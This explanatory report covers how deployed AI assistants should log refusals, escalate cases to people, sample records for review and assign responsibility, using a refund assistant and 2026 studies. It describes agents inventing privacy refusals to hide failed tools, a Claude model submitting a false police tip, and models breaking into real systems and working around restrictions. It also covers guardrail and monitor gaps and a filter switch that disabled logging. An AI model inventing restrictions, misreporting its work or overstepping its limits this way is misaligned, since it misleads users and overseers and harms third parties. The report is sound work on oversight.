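If a monthly report states that the shop's assistant refused 300 refunds, the number could mean that the rules worked 300 times or that the order database was down for an afternoon. The record should separate at least these outcomes:

| What happened | Component responsible | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| A check blocked the request, call or answer | Guardrail | Its verdict and the text it read |
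| The model declined by itself | Main model | Its answer, with no block before it |
| The search or lookup found nothing | Search or tool | Raw result with no matches |
| The tool failed | Tool | Error or malformed result |
| The check failed and the assistant stopped | Harness | Error or timeout in place of a verdict |
| An employee declined | Named person | Decision and reason |

A reply alone often doesn't show whether the assistant answered, refused or escalated. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a group's own papers. If the collection lacks the source for a question, the model decides whether to answer or decline, and a refusal reaches the user the same way as any other reply. But the search tools label their results as resolved, not found or thin evidence. If the log includes these labels, a reviewer can distinguish a refusal that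 followed a failed search from one where the model had the source.

#### Refusals by the guardrail and by the model

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a system's refusals came from its guardrail. They put WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two open models and tested each set-up with 100 harmful prompts.

When the guard blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed sentence and never runs the main model. Each refusal therefore comes from one or the other. The researchers counted the guard's blocks by searching for the exact sentence, and used another language model to identify refusals among the main model's replies. They then calculated

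guard's share of refusals = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised prompt, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% can't occur in a deployed system, because the guard would need the plain request that the sender had hidden. It arises when test software gives the guard that request from the test set instead of the text that was sent. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to reference code with a single prompt field, which can't hold both versions. They found the same gap in four other published test programs. A shop's log would have it too if it stored the request once, as though every check had read the same text, so the worked record names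 the text that each check read.

The total number of refusals can be high even when the guard contributes nothing. In another of their tests, a system whose guard could read the whole input refused all 100 harmful prompts, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. A system whose guard received none of the harmful content still refused 91, but the guard produced none of them. When the researchers gave text-only guards 300 inputs that the guards couldn't read, 200 of them harmless, the guards allowed every one, and these decisions would look like ordinary approvals in a log.

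The guard's share does not measure how much harm it prevented, since the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. A shop would have to run the same prompts without the guard to find out. The percentages also come from harmful test prompts, so they don't show what the split would be among a shop's ordinary customers. But the 41% to 45% range seems reproducible. When the researchers repeated the test, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts per set-up and the models refused 33 to 45.

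#### Broken tools and invented policies

A tool can also cause a refusal. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave agents 30 harmless requests, such as looking up an account balance, and replaced the tools' results with empty, incomplete or garbled ones, while each tool still reported success. Singh ran every request with four kinds of faulty result on four models, for a total of 480 runs, and excluded 84 that ended in errors.

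Of the 396 valid responses, 43.2% admitted a technical problem and 56.6% presented the faulty result as real data. In one response (0.25%), the agent refused by citing a restriction that didn't exist.

The 56.6% includes answers such as "no transactions found", not only made-up figures. That answer is misleading if the database has failed but correct if the account is empty, and a working database would also return an empty list for an account with no transactions. The difference between a fabricated and an honest answer can also be small. The study counts saying that no profile data is available as fabrication, but saying that the agent was unable to retrieve the profile as honest.

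Singh then added an instruction to prioritize privacy and not to share restricted or confidential information. Invented policy refusals rose to 15 of 380, or 3.95%. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and none concerned financial data or stock levels.

This is weak evidence about current assistants. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3, all far behind those in use in late 2026. The 15 cases give a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 6.4%. The study also had no comparison in which the tools worked. A model told to protect confidential information might have refused to show a complete medical record too. If so, the instruction, rather than the empty result, caused the refusal.

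The study identifies a way for a log to mislead its readers. Suppose the shop's order database fails and returns an empty list, and the assistant tells the customer that it can't discuss the order for privacy reasons. If the log contains only that answer, a reviewer will count it as a privacy refusal and may take it as a sign that the safeguards work, while the database stays broken.

Singh suggests automatically flagging cases where a tool returns an empty or malformed result and the answer contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". On the 396 responses without the privacy instruction, this raised no false alarms but missed the only invented refusal, which cited the limits of the agent's functions rather than a policy. A check like this can pick out some cases for a person to read, but only if the log contains the raw tool result.

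The assistant's explanation shows what the customer read, but it is poor evidence of why the refund failed. To show the cause, the harness needs to log the raw tool result and the name of the component that refused. These are in entries 7 and 10 of the worked record. If the assistant had wrongly blamed privacy rules, the employee could still tell from those entries that the order lookup had worked and that a rule about payment cards had stopped the refund.

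## Handing a decision to a person

In the refund case above, the customer reached an employee by pressing a button. A shop can't rely on customers to do this every time, because a customer who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask for help. The harness therefore needs rules for when to pass a case to an employee.

### What triggers an escalation

An uncertain score is one common reason to hand a decision to a person. The shop can set two thresholds on its request check, so that it allows requests that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9 and sends the rest to an employee. The Google DeepMind cascade worked the same way, with a language model in the employee's place. This method doesn't catch confident mistakes. For example, if a harmful request scores 0.1, the check allows it and the employee never sees it.

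The shop may want a person to decide on some actions regardless of the score, such as refunds above $500 or changes to a customer's bank details. Anthropic still recommends that users of Claude Code's auto mode personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

An assistant can also escalate when it lacks evidence. Carolina Guide, the university policy assistant, refers the student to a human adviser if no passage in its documents scores at least 0.15 for similarity to the question. If it finds passages but can't ground an answer in them, it refuses or escalates. In the main test by Torkian and Zhou, all 90 searches found something at least marginally relevant, so the test doesn't show how often real students would be referred. The assistant can also retrieve text that is similar to the question but wrong for it, as it did when it retrieved Columbia documents for a question about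 the Aiken campus.

Carolina Guide refused more questions when it needed more citations. Of 60 questions, it refused 5.0% with no citation required, 6.7% with one and 10.0% with three. The university requires one citation. Reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers without the citation rule and in none of 20 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. After a single false alarm, the agent only has to retry. At the measured false positive rate of 0.4%, the probability of three independent false alarms in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Three denials in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the check is consistently wrong about this kind of work,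 and a person can usually tell which.

The limit of twenty is much looser. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, it will have let about four through by the time it has blocked twenty.

Signs that someone may be in danger need their own trigger, because the request itself may be legitimate. For example, a customer might ask for a refund because a kettle gave a child an electric shock. The shop should grant the refund, so no refund check should stop the request, but an employee needs to know about the shock quickly.

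### What the employee needs to see

A prompt that reads "Approve refund of $40 to CARD-2?" gives an employee almost nothing to check. They also need the customer's own words, the order record, the reason for the escalation and a list of what the assistant has already done.

A summary written by the assistant can save time, but it may repeat the mistake that caused the problem. The assistant's account can also sway an employee, just as it could sway auto mode's classifier if Anthropic did not withhold it. It would be safer to show the request and the raw records first, with the assistant's account below them.

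Reviewers can understand some cases only by seeing more of the history. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the people who review flagged ChatGPT accounts read the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. The company limits their access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems.

The employee's approval should cover one exact call. If they approve $40 and the model then proposes $95, the harness has to ask again.

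### While the case waits

The harness can hold the refund call and save the state of the run, as in OpenAI's example of a cancelled order. Meanwhile, the assistant can tell the customer that an employee is looking at the refund and still answer a question about descaling the new kettle. When the decision arrives, the harness should look up the order again before acting, because another employee may have already issued the refund.

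The developer has to choose a default for when nobody is available. If silence counts as approval, the check fails open whenever the staff are busy. When Claude Code runs without an interface for asking the user, auto mode ends the process. The shop could leave the refund unpaid, save the case and tell the customer when to expect a reply.

That reply may take a while. Torkian and Zhou cite a 2023 survey at their university in which advisers took 24 to 48 hours to answer an email and students waited two to seven days for office hours. This delay is tolerable for a question about whether a course counts toward two degrees, but the answer would come too late for a student who has to drop a course tonight.

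An assistant has to respond immediately when someone's life is in danger. OpenAI has ChatGPT point users in distress to local crisis services, and to emergency help in the most serious cases, without waiting for a reviewer.

### How many reviewers a shop needs

Escalation works only if enough people are there to receive the cases. If the shop gets N requests a day, escalates a share q of them, spends m minutes on each case and has reviewers who each handle cases for h hours a day, then

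reviewers needed = Nqm / 60h

Suppose it gets 5,000 requests a day, a case takes six minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours of the working day on cases.

| Share escalated | Cases a day | Hours of work | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 3% | 150 | 15 | 3 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 9 |

These are averages, and cases don't arrive evenly. Three reviewers can close 30 cases an hour. If 40 come in during the hour after a faulty batch of kettles arrives, ten are still open when the hour ends, and the last customer waits another 20 minutes.

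Delays grow steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. For a single reviewer who is busy a share u of the time, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = m × u / (1 − u)

if cases arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. With six-minute cases, the average wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 114 minutes at 95%. A shop that staffs for exactly the expected workload will have very long queues.

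Escalating more cases also has diminishing returns. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 requests are harmful, and the 3% that the shop escalates include 40 of them. If escalating 10% raised this to 47, the shop would spend 35 more hours a day on review to have a person see seven more harmful requests, or five hours for each. The share of legitimate requests in the queue would rise from 73% to 91%.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of these cases that people have to decide. If auto mode asked the user about every call its classifier's first stage flagged, it would interrupt them 85 times per 1,000 harmless calls. The second stage blocks only four of those calls, and the agent usually finds another approach.

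### Routine approval

A reviewer who sees almost only legitimate requests may stop reading them. Outside auto mode, Claude Code by default asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the proposed commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether users read the approval prompts, someone has to plant a command that they should refuse.

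#### The planted command

Anthropic studied whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

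Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Asking them to approve every command in addition to running the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

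The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the decline may reflect which testers remained, since people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also paid to complete tasks in a test environment, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer who might lose a week of work. The 13.6% could therefore be well below the rate for people working on their own projects, though the testers' knowledge that they were being evaluated may have raised it.

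A bigger limitation is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier. Users have an advantage when a command looks ordinary but isn't what they meant, because only they know what they meant. Auto mode does much worse on such cases, and in the independent test with vague requests, its classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it judged. The study also counted only missed dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read together with auto mode's false positive rate, which comes from a different test.

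On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) fully accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on approval by auto mode or a person.

#### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model gave each session two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 for severity meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

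Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison covers real work, unlike the tester study, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions in total, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer, for example. The bias could also go the other way. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or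 the share of all sessions they represent, so readers can't check for this bias.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but would be weak evidence by itself.

#### Fewer and weightier questions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that they pay more attention to a question that comes up once and affects the whole job.

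But the figures don't prove it. Plans may need correcting more often than commands do, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they noticed a danger. A direct test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users object.

Other evidence also supports asking early. In the tests of stated scope described earlier, agents given the exact limits of their authorization proposed nothing outside them. Real users may state those limits less exactly, but asking at the start whose files the agent may delete could still prevent more damage than fifty approvals later.

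Asking too often also leads people to turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At the payroll company Gusto, fatigue was leading engineers to bypass permission checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode.

The shop's refund reviewers face the same risk. If they approve 97 of every 100 cases, the shop can't tell from the approval rate whether they are reading each case. It could find out by occasionally adding a fake case that they should refuse, such as a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the customer.

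### Reporting a user to the police

Sometimes the person who should act is outside the company. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems detected a ChatGPT account with activity related to gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home and then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

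The account did reach human reviewers. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the reviewers considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. 1News (2026) reported the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

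OpenAI considered alerting the police at the time, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed to the Vancouver Sun that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting.

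#### What OpenAI changed

The basic rule still refers to an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI can now find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

In her letter, she dates the work on these criteria to "several months" before February 26, so it apparently began before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts OpenAI banned under the older criteria. An organization that lowers its threshold has to reopen old cases if it wants the change to apply to people it already knows about.

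The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It promised to improve the system and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

By April 2026, OpenAI was describing a process in which automated systems flag an account and trained reviewers dismiss the case, send it for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, or ban the user. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban, but a report to the police is harder to undo because officers may already have visited the user's home.

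#### The case for reporting less

A rule requiring the company to report the account, which is easy to favor after a shooting, would also apply to everyone else whose messages look similar. People write to ChatGPT about violence because they are frightened by the news, angry at someone or working on a novel.

Attacks are so rare that any broad rule for referring accounts to the police would mostly refer people who are not planning one. As an invented example, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent content, and ten belong to people planning an attack. A rule that refers nine of those ten and 5% of the others would report about 500 people who had planned nothing, and more than 98% of referrals would be mistaken.

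Each mistaken referral gives a person's private conversations to the police. According to Edelson, OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. But referrals might prevent deaths, and a reasonable company could accept many mistaken ones for that possibility. Nobody has established whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented this attack.

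Under Korean law, a company may face legal risk whether or not it reports a user, according to Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the South Korean news site iNews24. Reporting could lead to a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify sharing personal data, and staying silent could lead to claims of negligence. Jung adds that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may, perversely, bear more responsibility than one that never looks. Jung recommends settling in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision.

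In April, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits over OpenAI's decision, and another 30 followed in September, by Jung's count. The plaintiffs say the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police, though the apology is not an admission of liability. British Columbia sued separately on September 21, also alleging a failure to warn.

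#### Steps short of the police

A company also has options between banning an account and calling the police. Reuters reported that under changes OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) notes that since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. They may also receive one if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress, but they can't read the teenager's conversations.

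These alerts can fail too. A report that Chakarian (2026) covered for the Los Angeles Times in October found that ChatGPT's safeguards against teen suicide had failed to alert parents.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the new threshold, an outsider would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous, and how many dangerous people the company never referred. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

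## Reviewing the records and assigning responsibility

Most of the shop's cases never reach an employee. The log records each one, but the shop learns from a record only when somebody reads it. At 5,000 requests a day, nobody can read every record, so the shop has to choose which ones to review.

### Why blocked cases are not enough

Refusals are the obvious place to start because customers complain about them. In the earlier example of 10,100 proposed refunds, an employee who reads all 290 blocked cases will find the 200 wrongful blocks but none of the ten improper refunds that the check allowed, which are among the other 9,810 cases.

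If the check had allowed 1,000 improper refunds instead of ten, its false negative rate would be 92% instead of 10%, but the 290 records would look the same. The shop can tell these two situations apart only by reviewing the allowed cases.

Appeals likewise help to estimate how many accounts were wrongly banned, but not how many broke the rules and were never banned. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, there were about 20,000 wrongful bans in total. That estimate may be too high, because people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

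### How many records to read

To estimate how often the assistant goes wrong, the shop can draw cases at random from the whole log, answers as well as refusals. If a share p of all cases contains a fault, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of cases, the chance that a random sample of 100 cases contains no examples of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 cases hasn't shown that the assistant is free of such faults.

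The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when a sample is clean. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Cases read, all without fault | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of cases are faulty |
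|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer notices only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(sn). For example, if a reviewer who catches half of all faults finds none in 100 cases, the limit on the fault rate is 6%. The shop can estimate s by planting cases with known faults, as it would to test its refund reviewers.

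### Reading more of the risky cases

Random samples are inefficient at finding rare faults. Suppose the shop has time to read 200 of the 9,810 refunds that its check allowed. If it picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten improper refunds is about 19%.

Suppose 500 of the allowed refunds were unusually large or went to accounts with earlier disputes, and this group includes eight of the ten improper refunds. If the shop reads 100 cases from this group and 100 from the rest, the chance of finding at least one improper refund rises to about 84%.

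The shop then has to weight the results. If the reviewer finds two improper refunds in the risky sample and none in the other, it would be wrong to report 2 out of 200, or 1%. Each case in the risky sample stands for five cases, so

estimated improper refunds = Σ (cases in group × faults found / cases read) = 500 × 2/100 + 9,310 × 0/100 = 10

or about 0.1% of the allowed refunds. This happens to be exactly right, but the shop can't know that. A clean sample of 100 still allows a fault rate of up to 3%, which in a group of 9,310 would be about 280 improper refunds. That is why the ordinary cases need a sample of their own, even though reading them is mostly dull.

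### Two reviewers

Whether a refusal was right is often a matter of judgment, so two people should read some of the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts. It also helps to hide the guardrail's decision until they have given their verdicts.

The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose both read 100 refusals. They agree that 85 were right and that five were wrong, and they split on the other ten, with each reviewer calling five of those wrong. They agree 90% of the time. But each of them calls 90% of refusals right, so two people who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

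κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.44, the two reviewers often disagree about which refusals were wrong, which is what the review was meant to determine. The usual cause is an unclear policy, in which case the shop should rewrite the policy before it changes anything else.

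### From corrections to thresholds

Reviewers' verdicts can show where a check's threshold should be. If a missed harmful request costs M and a wrongful block costs B, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is greater than

B / (B + M)

If the shop considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful block, it should block whenever more than 10% of similar requests are harmful. Suppose its threshold is 0.50, and reviewers find that 30 of 200 allowed requests with scores between 0.40 and 0.50 were harmful. That is 15%, so the shop should lower the threshold to 0.40 or below.

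The shop could never have learned this from its blocked requests. A reviewer who reads only those will find only wrongful blocks, so every correction makes the check looser. If the shop reacts only to incidents, every correction makes the check stricter. Reading cases on both sides of the threshold avoids both problems. The shop should then test the new threshold on cases it didn't use to choose that threshold, and record who changed it and when.

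Some corrections change what the assistant does rather than a threshold. In case R-20817, the rule about payment cards worked as written, but the customer's original card had expired. The remedy is to have the assistant offer a gift card first when the original card has expired.

### Utah's three stages of review

A new assistant has no record to sample from, so a cautious deployer starts by reviewing everything. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial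 Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state also added two other pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans.

The first stage works like a check on a tool call, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the physician can only correct the mistake afterward. If the first 100 prescriptions were all sound, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 12 bad prescriptions among the next 400 patients. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

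After 500 patients without a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.6%. This limit applies to later patients only if they resemble the first 500 and the AI stays the same. A new model version, or an advertising campaign that brings in much younger patients, would be a good reason to return to an earlier stage.

Weekly samples are slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose an update introduces a fault in 1% of prescriptions, and physicians read 20 of the 400 that the AI issues each week. Each sample has about an 18% chance of including a faulty prescription, so the physicians would take five or six weeks on average to find the first, and by then about 22 patients would have received one. Some harm, such as a rash that starts two weeks later, is also not yet in the record when physicians review it, so they need follow-up reports from patients to learn of it.

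### A record that nobody read for ten weeks

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., an Anthropic model submitted an invented tip to the Philadelphia police about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with several other cases in which its models submitted sensitive forms, exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions.

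The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. On a page with a police tip form, it submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police department's email system treated the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

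Anthropic had recorded the run, so it could later quote the tip word for word. But it didn't find the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay to the order in which Anthropic reviewed old test transcripts. The company started in July with cybersecurity tests and reached the tests it considered lower-risk last.

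That order was reasonable because Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic ranked the tests by purpose, not by what the model did in them. Searching all the logs for forms sent to government websites might have found the tip much sooner. According to Novaknown, Anthropic's agents also submitted 19 incomplete visa applications in August, when the record of the tip was still unread.

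The police learned of the tip nine days after Anthropic found it. The department dates the notice to October 7, while Anthropic's report gives October 8 and describes the notice as directly following the company's technical review. Faster log review would have shortened the first 72 days but not these nine, which depended on when Anthropic chose to tell the people affected. The department called the whole delay "unacceptable".

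#### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched a collection of 481 million transcripts for further break-ins. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a one in 48,000 chance of including any particular transcript, so reading at random would almost certainly have missed the tip.

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

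It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude read the flagged transcripts. One person reading them at two minutes each, six hours a day, would have needed more than 200 years of work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

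Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how many incidents the search misses. The result was also limited to serious cases. Anthropic published the result on September 9, 19 days before finding the false tip, which it considers much less severe.

The company has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in a test. Since the company already knew those cases, the test doesn't show how the tools would handle a new one.

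#### A switch that also turned off the log

In another case at Anthropic, about 50,000 contractors had access to its models with the filters for biological weapons turned off, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The setting that stopped the filters from blocking also stopped them from recording what they flagged. A reviewer of the flagged messages would have found none from these contractors, and might have concluded that they had done nothing suspicious.

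Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the contractors' messages. Developers can avoid this by giving blocking and logging separate switches.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the act lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, grading exams and law enforcement. AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk. An assistant that handles retail refunds is almost certainly not in either group.

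The act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A company can be both, for example if it builds a hiring assistant on a rented model and uses it under its own name.

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and it doesn't ask for hash chains.
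- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer's logs.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

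The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the evidence. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report most serious incidents within 15 days of someone becoming aware of them. Such a deadline might have sped up a slow notification, but it would not ensure that anyone reads the logs.

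The act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes what logging software should be able to do and how to structure the events. A system that complies with a standard is legally presumed to comply with the act only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

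### The pressure to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, allows organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and a possible future audit is a weak purpose. The shop could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few months, keep the verdicts and versions for longer, and make an exception for disputed cases.

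A court can override such a schedule. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, the newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so the order affected many people who had no part in the lawsuit and believed their conversations were gone.

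OpenAI reasonably objected that this broke its privacy promises. The newspaper was also reasonably concerned that users who had obtained its articles through ChatGPT might be especially likely to delete their chats, which would make the remaining logs a biased sample.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The dispute then moved to who could read them. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI replied that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names offers limited protection when people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their chats.

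### What a log can establish about responsibility

If a refund goes wrong and the customer, the shop, the model's developer and the payment company all blame one another, a good log can often show which part failed.

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who controlled that part |
|---|---|---|
| The customer falsely claims that a kettle was cracked | The claim appears only in the customer's message | User |
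| A mistyped limit allows a $5,000 refund | The rule's version, and its verdict on the call | Deployer |
| The model refunds the toaster instead of the kettle | A correct order record, followed by a call with the wrong item | Provider of the model, and the deployer that let the call through |
| The payment system pays twice | One call in the log and two payments on the statement | Tool supplier |

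Responsibility is hardest to assign in the third row. The model made the mistake, but the shop knew that models make mistakes and chose to run refunds without a check on the item. The log shows both facts, but not how much each should count. In the first row, the log doesn't even show that the claim was false.

No single party has all the evidence. The shop has the harness's log, the model company knows which version it served, and the payment company has the statement. If they all store the same case number, an investigator can match their records. Each party also has a reason to take better care of records that favor it, so it helps if their contract specifies what each must keep.

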